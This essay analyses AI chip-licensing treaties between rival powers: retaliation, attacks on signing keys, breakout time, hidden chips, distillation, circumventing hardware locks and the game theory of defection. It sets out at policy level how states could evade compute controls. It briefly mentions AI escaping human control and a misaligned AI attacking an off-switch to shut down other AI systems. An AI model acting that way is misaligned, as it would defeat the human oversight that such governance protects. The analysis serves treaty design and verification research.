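*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game. If they play only once, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other. Adding the option of a preemptive strike makes the game less stable, while including shared dangers, such as AI escaping human control, makes cooperation more attractive. If the countries could refuse to renew licenses instead of sabotaging each other, each would still have an incentive to act against the other, although requiring both signatures for renewal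 would make a first refusal more harmful to the country that refused.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites Iran's use of drones to target data centers. This shows that states are willing to target AI infrastructure, but not how they would respond if a license lapsed.

### Retaliation, armies and hospitals

If two countries sign licenses for each other's chips and one responds to a refused renewal by refusing to renew the other's, both lose computing power. Both can get it back by signing again, perhaps a few thousand chips at a time so that neither has to restore all of the other's licenses first. A country that depends on a foreign issuer but signs no licenses itself can't respond in kind. It would have to retaliate some other way, such as by cutting off exports or attacking networks, and the two countries might have no agreed way to stop.

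Refusing a renewal is more dangerous when the chips have military uses. Aarne and Petrie note that if a country's military were largely AI-based, whoever controlled the AI would in effect control the country. Their concern is civilian control at home, but the same problem arises if military chips need a foreign signature to keep running. If a country's early-warning system ran on licensed chips, its government might see a refusal as an attempt to blind it before an attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger."

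Hendrycks and colleagues describe how dependence grows through many small decisions, until halting AI would threaten people's livelihoods and leave a military outmatched. A license that caused little disruption when a treaty took effect could therefore become a serious threat ten years later, even if its terms never changed. If hospitals and power grids relied on the licensed systems, the public would also press for quick action, since people could die while diplomats negotiated.

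### Attacks on the issuer

A country refused renewal would want to steal the signing keys so it could license its own chips. Its rival might want to destroy the keys, especially if it had secretly freed its own chips from the license requirement. Cutting the issuer off from the chips could help anyone who wanted both countries' computers to stop.

Petrie proposes countermeasures for all three attacks, but some of them conflict. Backups protect against destruction but give thieves more places to search. Suppose that in a given year each storage site has a 1% chance of losing its copy and a separate 1% chance of leaking it. With five sites, the chance of losing every copy drops to 1 in 10 billion, but the chance of at least one leak rises to 4.9%. If five governments each keep five copies and three signatures are required, a thief needs leaks from three governments, which has about a 0.1% chance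 of happening. Petrie would also encrypt the backups, so that a stolen copy would be useless on its own. These probabilities assume independent failures, but a wartime enemy would attack many sites at once.

Petrie's answer to an isolated issuer is to make licenses last long enough to restore contact, but this would fail in a blackout because restarting a chip resets its allowance to zero. A blackout on day 2 of a 14-day license would erase the remaining 12 days, and the chips couldn't run until new licenses arrived. An accuser could therefore announce a refusal and then cut the target's power, ending the exposure window at once. An ordinary grid failure during a crisis could look like the same tactic.

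A single off-switch could also attract attackers who belong to neither side. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks how to protect such a switch from hackers and from a misaligned AI trying to shut down other AI systems. It also warns that false alarms could be costly.

### Safeguards and their price

The issuer could make the shift in power smaller by renewing three-quarters of a country's licenses, then half, instead of refusing them all. In the bargaining example, if the first cut lowered the accused's chance of winning from 50% to 45%, war would be worth 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495 to the accuser, slightly less than it already holds. The accused could then wait safely. But if the cut lowered the accused's chance to 40%, war would be worth 0.54 to the accuser, and waiting would be dangerous again. A government that expected the cuts to continue might also act after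 the first one. Small cuts also do little to stop large training runs. At the rate used earlier, 75,000 chips could reach the US–China draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 11 hours, compared with 8 hours for 100,000.

A warning period gives diplomats time to find a settlement and technicians time to rule out a fault, but it also gives the accused party more time to use its systems. If licenses had to continue for seven days after a warning, 100,000 chips could perform another 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 21 times the draft's limit. The parties could shorten this delay by agreeing in advance which violations would lead to which cuts. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to make the steps of escalation clear to each other.

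An automatic extension after a technical fault would stop an outage from becoming a crisis, but the chip can't determine whether a fault has occurred. If it extended its license whenever it received no refusal, the owner would block the refusals. A third country could decide instead, signing a 48-hour extension unless the issuer had sent it a signed refusal. Each extension would allow 100,000 chips to perform at most 6 × 10²⁴ further operations. The third country would be as exposed to theft and pressure as the neutral party in an escrow. Limiting it to one extension per outage would keep it from becoming a substitute issuer.

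Exempting hospitals, early-warning systems and other essential services would remove the most dangerous reasons to retaliate. The issuer could sign year-long licenses for a registered list of chips, so that it couldn't cut them off during a dispute. But a state could use those chips for other work. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip can't easily determine even whether it is controlling a drone, much less whether the drone carries packages or bombs. Inspectors would have to check what the exempt chips were doing, and governments are least likely to let inspectors into military sites.

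Some researchers would rather make countries better able to withstand AI shocks than rely on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient in order to deter conflict. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Backup systems that could run without AI for a few weeks would give a refused government less reason to act before its licenses expired. Unlike exempt chips, they would not add to the computing power a violator could use, but they would make refusal a weaker penalty.

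## How a party could prepare to break out and how that could be noticed

*Breakout* means leaving the agreement's limits, openly or secretly, with chips or models that keep working when licenses are refused. A country that openly builds backup systems for its hospitals also makes refusal less effective, but one planning to violate the agreement would want more than that. It could prepare by saving up licenses, gathering chips that need none, keeping a readable copy of a model or training a replacement, finding a way around the locks, or obtaining the keys that sign licenses and firmware. Nobody has tried any of this against a treaty license, so the evidence comes from design papers and from China's efforts to replace American chips.

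### Breakout time

In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough material for one bomb. In a licensing agreement, it can mean the time from when a license is refused until the party regains the capability the refusal was meant to take away.

Suppose a country has 100,000 accelerators, 10,000 of which need no license, and uses all of them for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. At the rate used earlier, about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a day, the run takes 33 days. The issuer announces a refusal when the run is 60% complete, so the full fleet would need another 13.2 days. Once the licenses lapse, the 10,000 other chips continue at a tenth of the speed. If the licensed chips have *w* days left when the issuer refuses,

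breakout time = *w* + (13.2 − *w*) ÷ 0.1.

With seven days left, the country finishes in about 69 days. The table shows how the result changes with the exposure window and the share of computing outside the scheme.

| Share of computing outside the scheme | 1 day left on licenses | 7 days left | 14 days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 612 days | 318 days | 13 days |
| 10% | 123 days | 69 days | 13 days |
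| 25% | 50 days | 32 days | 13 days |

If the licenses have 14 days left when renewal is refused, the run finishes before they expire, and the refusal has no effect on it. With fewer days left, each extra day lets a country with a tenth of its computing outside the scheme finish the run nine days sooner.

The example assumes that the country can move its half-trained model to the unlicensed chips. Under the flexHEG rule that Petrie and colleagues describe, licensed devices would not send a large model to unprotected hardware. The country would then have to restart training on its 10,000 unlicensed chips, which would take 331 days.

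Breakout is much faster if the country only wants to run a model it already has in readable form. If the 10,000 chips were B200s, they could hold about 1,250 copies of a model with a trillion weights, and the country could start them the same day. Refusing to renew the country's licenses would reduce the number of users it could serve, but the country would still have the model.

### Saving up licenses

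An owner that receives licenses faster than it uses them builds up a reserve. If the country in the example received full licenses but ran its chips at 90% of full load, it would save a week's worth of full-load computing every 70 days. Together with the seven days left on its current licenses, that reserve would let it finish the run before any chip stopped. It would give up a tenth of its computing for those ten weeks, which it could explain as maintenance.

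The issuer should find a stockpile of unused licenses easier to notice than any other preparation, because it signed every license and can calculate the largest possible reserve. Petrie suggests requiring attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before the issuer signs more. Electricity use is an outside check, since a data center that draws much less power than its licenses imply is probably not using them all. An agreement could also cap the allowance a chip can hold.

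A reserve only postpones the lapse, because the country has no way to add to it after a refusal.

### Chips outside the scheme

A country could gather chips without license checks by holding back older ones when the agreement begins, smuggling in more, or making its own. Hiding chips it already owns takes little time if it starts before inspectors take an inventory, but building a new supply takes years.

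A state could afford the chips themselves. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the top version of Huawei's current accelerator, which has roughly half the computing power of an H100. At that price, chips equal to 10,000 H100s would cost about $400 million, not counting buildings and power. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so the same capacity would cost $160 million.

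Huawei's response to US export controls shows how a party can stockpile before a cut-off. Epoch AI estimates that the company stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign processor wafers and memory in 2024 and 2025. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processor parts from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korean suppliers, but only after Huawei had used them. In Epoch AI's model, the stockpile runs out in 2026, after supporting about two years of production.

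#### How good the substitutes are

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the gap at roughly 25 to 1. The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China is also unlikely to make its own advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, until after 2030.

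These comparisons matter for commercial competition, but for a treaty, a party's chips have to be compared with the agreed limit. A chip industry too weak to compete with Nvidia could still make enough chips to break a strict agreement. One percent of Nvidia's 2026 output is about 230,000 H100s. Under the earlier assumptions, those chips could reach the US–China draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half hours.

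Huawei's chips now run leading Chinese models for large numbers of users. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek disclosed figures from two hours of serving its V4.1 Flash model to customers on the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and that the system typically began answering in 277 milliseconds. The system reused earlier results for most of that input, which greatly reduces the computation needed. DeepSeek also published the code, which supports Nvidia's chips as well.

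Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, though they could train on Chinese ones at extra cost. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed an earlier DeepSeek model. More recently, the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. A country could not plausibly train a model that large on a few hidden racks, but the claim, if true, suggests that the obstacle is now cost and delay more than feasibility.

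Serving users on domestic chips also helps with training indirectly. In *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (科技日报 [Science and Technology Daily], 2026), researcher Zhong Xinlong says that moving more everyday services to domestic chips could free high-end chips to develop the next generation of models. Under a licensing agreement, the same move would keep a country's public services running if its licenses lapsed. It would also look like ordinary industrial policy, so other parties could learn little from it about the country's intentions.

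Most countries can't follow China's example. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad. TechNode lists a December report that Huawei's cloud business is offering Ascend 950 computing to overseas customers, but a country that rented it would depend on a Chinese supplier instead of the license issuer.

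#### What outsiders can see

Large sites are hard to hide, though measuring their capacity is also difficult. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses commercial satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It estimates from the type, size and number of cooling units that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. In one image, colored "ghosts" around the cooling fans indicated that the fans were turning.

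They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate what was inside. Their central estimate is that the operating chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the chips worked as efficiently as in the earlier examples, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about four days.

The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. That range is wider than the whole fleet in the breakout example, even though Huawei was not trying to hide the site. National totals are even less certain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. An inspector relying on such estimates could find a new site but could easily miss a tenth of a country's computing power inside a declared one.

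Chip factories are relatively easy to watch. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates watching for new chip factories as "high" in readiness, meaning that no technical obstacle remains. It rates inspections of existing factories and controls on equipment as "medium." Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for frontier chips infeasible today because of their size and complexity. Three companies make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, so tracking it could reveal supplies that are unaccounted for.

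Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could spread chip production so that none could make advanced chips alone. This would be hard to sustain if countries feared being cut off. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which export controls that are too strict speed up a rival's domestic industry. Refusing licenses too readily could have the same effect.

In the example, refusal still takes away 90% of the country's computing and delays the training run by eight weeks. The delay shrinks each year the country adds chips of its own.

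### Readable weights and replacement models

A developer normally has a readable copy of its own model from the start. A recipient would have to extract a copy from protected hardware, which could take a long time, but it could then store the file on ordinary disks at almost no cost.

Copying a model's decrypted weights would leave no sign outside the building. The best evidence might come after a license renewal was refused, if services that depended on the model kept working. A country that stopped requesting renewals for a model its ministries still used would also raise suspicion. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of security for model weights as medium. They rate the readiness of models that can run only on particular hardware as low, meaning that nobody has built even a working prototype.

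Preparing a replacement model takes longer but doesn't require breaking a lock. Training one from scratch with 10²⁶ operations would occupy the example country's full fleet for 33 days. Ansari reports that fine-tuning an open-weight model typically needs less than 1% of the computing used in its original training. One percent of 10²⁶ operations would take the fleet about eight hours, or the 10,000 unlicensed chips a little over three days.

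Training a replacement on the restricted model's own output, or *distillation*, also takes much less computing than starting from scratch, according to Ansari. Unusually heavy or systematic use while the license was still valid would be a sign of this. The issuer could limit the number of answers per license, though this would also restrict honest users. Chinese companies have already used American models this way. Michael Parekh writes in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (2026) that in November American authorities and AI companies moved to block distillation, along with the use of smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

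Refusing a decryption license would still deny the country future versions of the model. Refusing a chip license would also stop it from running a leaked copy or a replacement model, unless it had unlicensed hardware.

### A way around the locks, held in reserve

A party could study the locks in secret, find a weakness and wait to use it until the others refused to renew its licenses. Finding one would probably take a specialized laboratory and years of work. The time needed to unlock the chips would then depend on whether the weakness was physical or in the software. If technicians had to alter each chip and could unlock 20 a day, they would need 500 days to unlock 10,000. A software flaw might let the party unlock every chip within hours.

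Ansari argues that locks don't have to be unbreakable. Against companies and well-funded groups outside government, they need only make evasion more expensive than compliance. Against states, they should leave evidence of tampering that inspectors can find later. Looking for such evidence works for physical attacks, but a software weakness that nobody has used leaves little evidence.

Aarne and Petrie propose several ways to detect the laboratory work. Devices could log when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain the gaps to inspectors. Owners would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that nobody could report a chip as broken and then study it. Intelligence agencies would watch for researchers who suddenly changed their behavior in ways that suggested a secret project.

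To make it harder to plant a weakness in the factory, Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors take apart about one in every thousand finished devices. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 10,000 it would be above 99.99%. The check helps only if the inspectors recognize the flaw. Assigning finished devices to customers at random would keep whoever planted the flaw from buying the whole compromised batch.

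Under another proposal, rival blocs would build the secure enclosures around each other's chips, which would give each bloc a reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie warn against having the blocs build each other's guarantee processors, because one bloc could deliberately put a flaw in the license check that let it restrict the other's chips.

Frequent firmware updates would also shrink a party's secret reserve of weaknesses. If licenses require recent firmware, the party must keep installing updates like any other owner until it breaks out, and any update might fix a weakness it has been saving. It could keep some chips on the old version only by reporting them missing.

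Refusing to renew licenses would still work against a physical workaround, because most of the chips would stop before technicians could modify them. It would not affect chips that a software flaw had allowed to run without a license.

### Signing and firmware keys

A signer would need the help of two allies or two stolen keys to renew its own licenses under a 3-of-5 rule. Nobody can say how long theft would take, and it might cost little compared with a data center. The political damage from being caught stealing a treaty partner's keys would be much greater than the expense.

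A party that obtained the chip manufacturer's firmware key could install firmware that skips the license check, since secure boot accepts any firmware signed with that key. A license that needs five governments' signatures would therefore be only as secure as one company's key. The agreements Aarne and Petrie describe would close this gap by requiring the same governments to sign firmware.

A stolen key may leave no trace until someone uses it. The clearest sign would be a data center that kept running after its licenses had lapsed, which the issuer could check at large sites by looking for moving cooling fans. Replacing keys regularly through firmware updates would make a previously stolen key useless, provided the thief was still pretending to comply and installed the update. A thief openly in breach could decline the update, and refusing to issue new licenses would then not stop any chip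 that accepted the stolen key.

### When defecting pays

A party that can break out may still decide not to. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when two rival powers would keep an agreement. They assign a value of 1 to the status quo in which both cooperate. If one defects, the other soon follows and a race begins. The model has three quantities:

- *U* is the value of winning the race, compared with the status quo.
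- *q* is the chance that the side that defects first will win.
- *r* is the risk that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or loss of control of AI.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth zero. Defecting is then worth *U* × (1 − *r*) × *q*, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie set *U* at 1.5. They estimate that it would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in direct proportion to the amount, and close to 1 if states cared little for gains beyond what they have. They set *r* at 10%, partly because the median respondent in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They conclude that both sides would probably keep the agreement if the first defector's chance of winning were no more than 75%.

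At exactly those values, however, defecting is worth

1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125,

which is slightly better than cooperating. The risk of catastrophe has to exceed 1 − 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.75), or 11.1%, before cooperation pays. Their appendix gives the correct limit for a 10% risk, a 74% chance of winning, so the error is only one of rounding. It does show how close their example is to the edge.

| First defector's chance of winning | Value of defecting at 10% risk | Risk above which cooperation pays |
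|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | Cooperation always pays |
| 75% | 1.01 | 11.1% |
| 90% | 1.22 | 25.9% |
| 100% | 1.35 | 33.3% |

The bottom row also uses a corrected version of a rule in the appendix. Aarne and Petrie write that cooperation is stable, whatever the chance of winning, if *r* is greater than 1 ÷ *U*. The rule should be *r* greater than 1 − 1 ÷ *U*. The correct threshold is 33%, not 67%, for *U* = 1.5, and 75%, not 25%, for *U* = 4, so the printed rule would make some very tempting races look safe when they are not.

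Assuming that losing is worth nothing also makes cooperation look more attractive. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.2, the first defector in the 75% case would prefer to cooperate only if it put the risk at 14.9% or higher. All these numbers represent a government's beliefs, and a government confident in its own engineers could put the risk far lower than outside researchers do.

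The same reasoning applies to joining. If an equal status quo is worth 1, a country with an 80% chance of winning the race would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from staying out. To get the country to join, its rival would have to offer concessions that made the agreement worth at least 8% more to the country than an equal status quo.

### Why locks can be less stable than verification

Aarne and Petrie expect that, in most cases, an agreement will be more stable with chips that only report forbidden work than with chips that block it, because a side that detects cheating can begin racing immediately. The first defector gains only a small lead, and its chance of winning stays near 50%. With the other values unchanged, defecting is then worth 0.68, much less than cooperating.

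If both sides' chips were locked, a state that had secretly prepared a way around the locks would start with working chips, while its rival, still bound by the rules, might need months to free its own. Locks stop sudden violations, but they would also delay the rival's response to one that succeeded. If this advantage raised the defector's chance of winning to 90%, defecting would be worth 1.22.

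The worst case is a *one-sided failure*, in which one state finds a flaw that unlocks nearly all its chips at once and then refuses to sign any change that would unlock other states' chips. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make locks unacceptable to major states. It could also push each government to look for a way around its own locks, purely as insurance, and its rivals would have trouble telling that research from preparation for an attack.

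The parties could agree in advance on an emergency release, allowing the remaining signers to lift the restrictions on their own chips without the consent of a state that has broken out. This would let them respond faster and reduce the reward for defecting first. But it would also give a group of signers a lawful way to escape the restrictions by accusing another state, so they would need strong evidence, such as a data center visibly running without licenses.

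Locks become safer than verification alone if a state could do catastrophic damage or gain an unbeatable advantage by breaking the rules for a few hours. Locks would prevent the sudden move, while under verification alone a rival would be free to respond, but too late. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not consider such a fast victory plausible, provided that verification worked in close to real time. Verification alone also leaves every participant with a large stock of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, all of them could turn to forbidden work at once, and the race would be faster and more dangerous.

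If a violation happens outside the locks, expiring licenses offer a way to slow the violator without requiring anyone else to join a race, which neither arrangement offers by itself. Suppose inspectors find a secret data center with a tenth of a country's computing, while the other 90% still needs signatures. If refusing those signatures lowered the country's chance of winning from 75% to 55%, defecting would be worth 0.74 instead of 1.01. If the country had a working way around its locks or a set of stolen keys, refusal would not lower its chances at all.

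Real violations are rarely as clear as the single act of defection in the model. Aarne and Petrie describe violations ranging from refusing one inspection, to researching the locks in private, to training a forbidden model in secret. They think an agreement could survive the discovery of a small violation if the violator hadn't gained much of a lead. But if one secret data center were found, the other parties would wonder how many more existed, and the violator might have to accept more intrusive inspections for a time to regain their trust.
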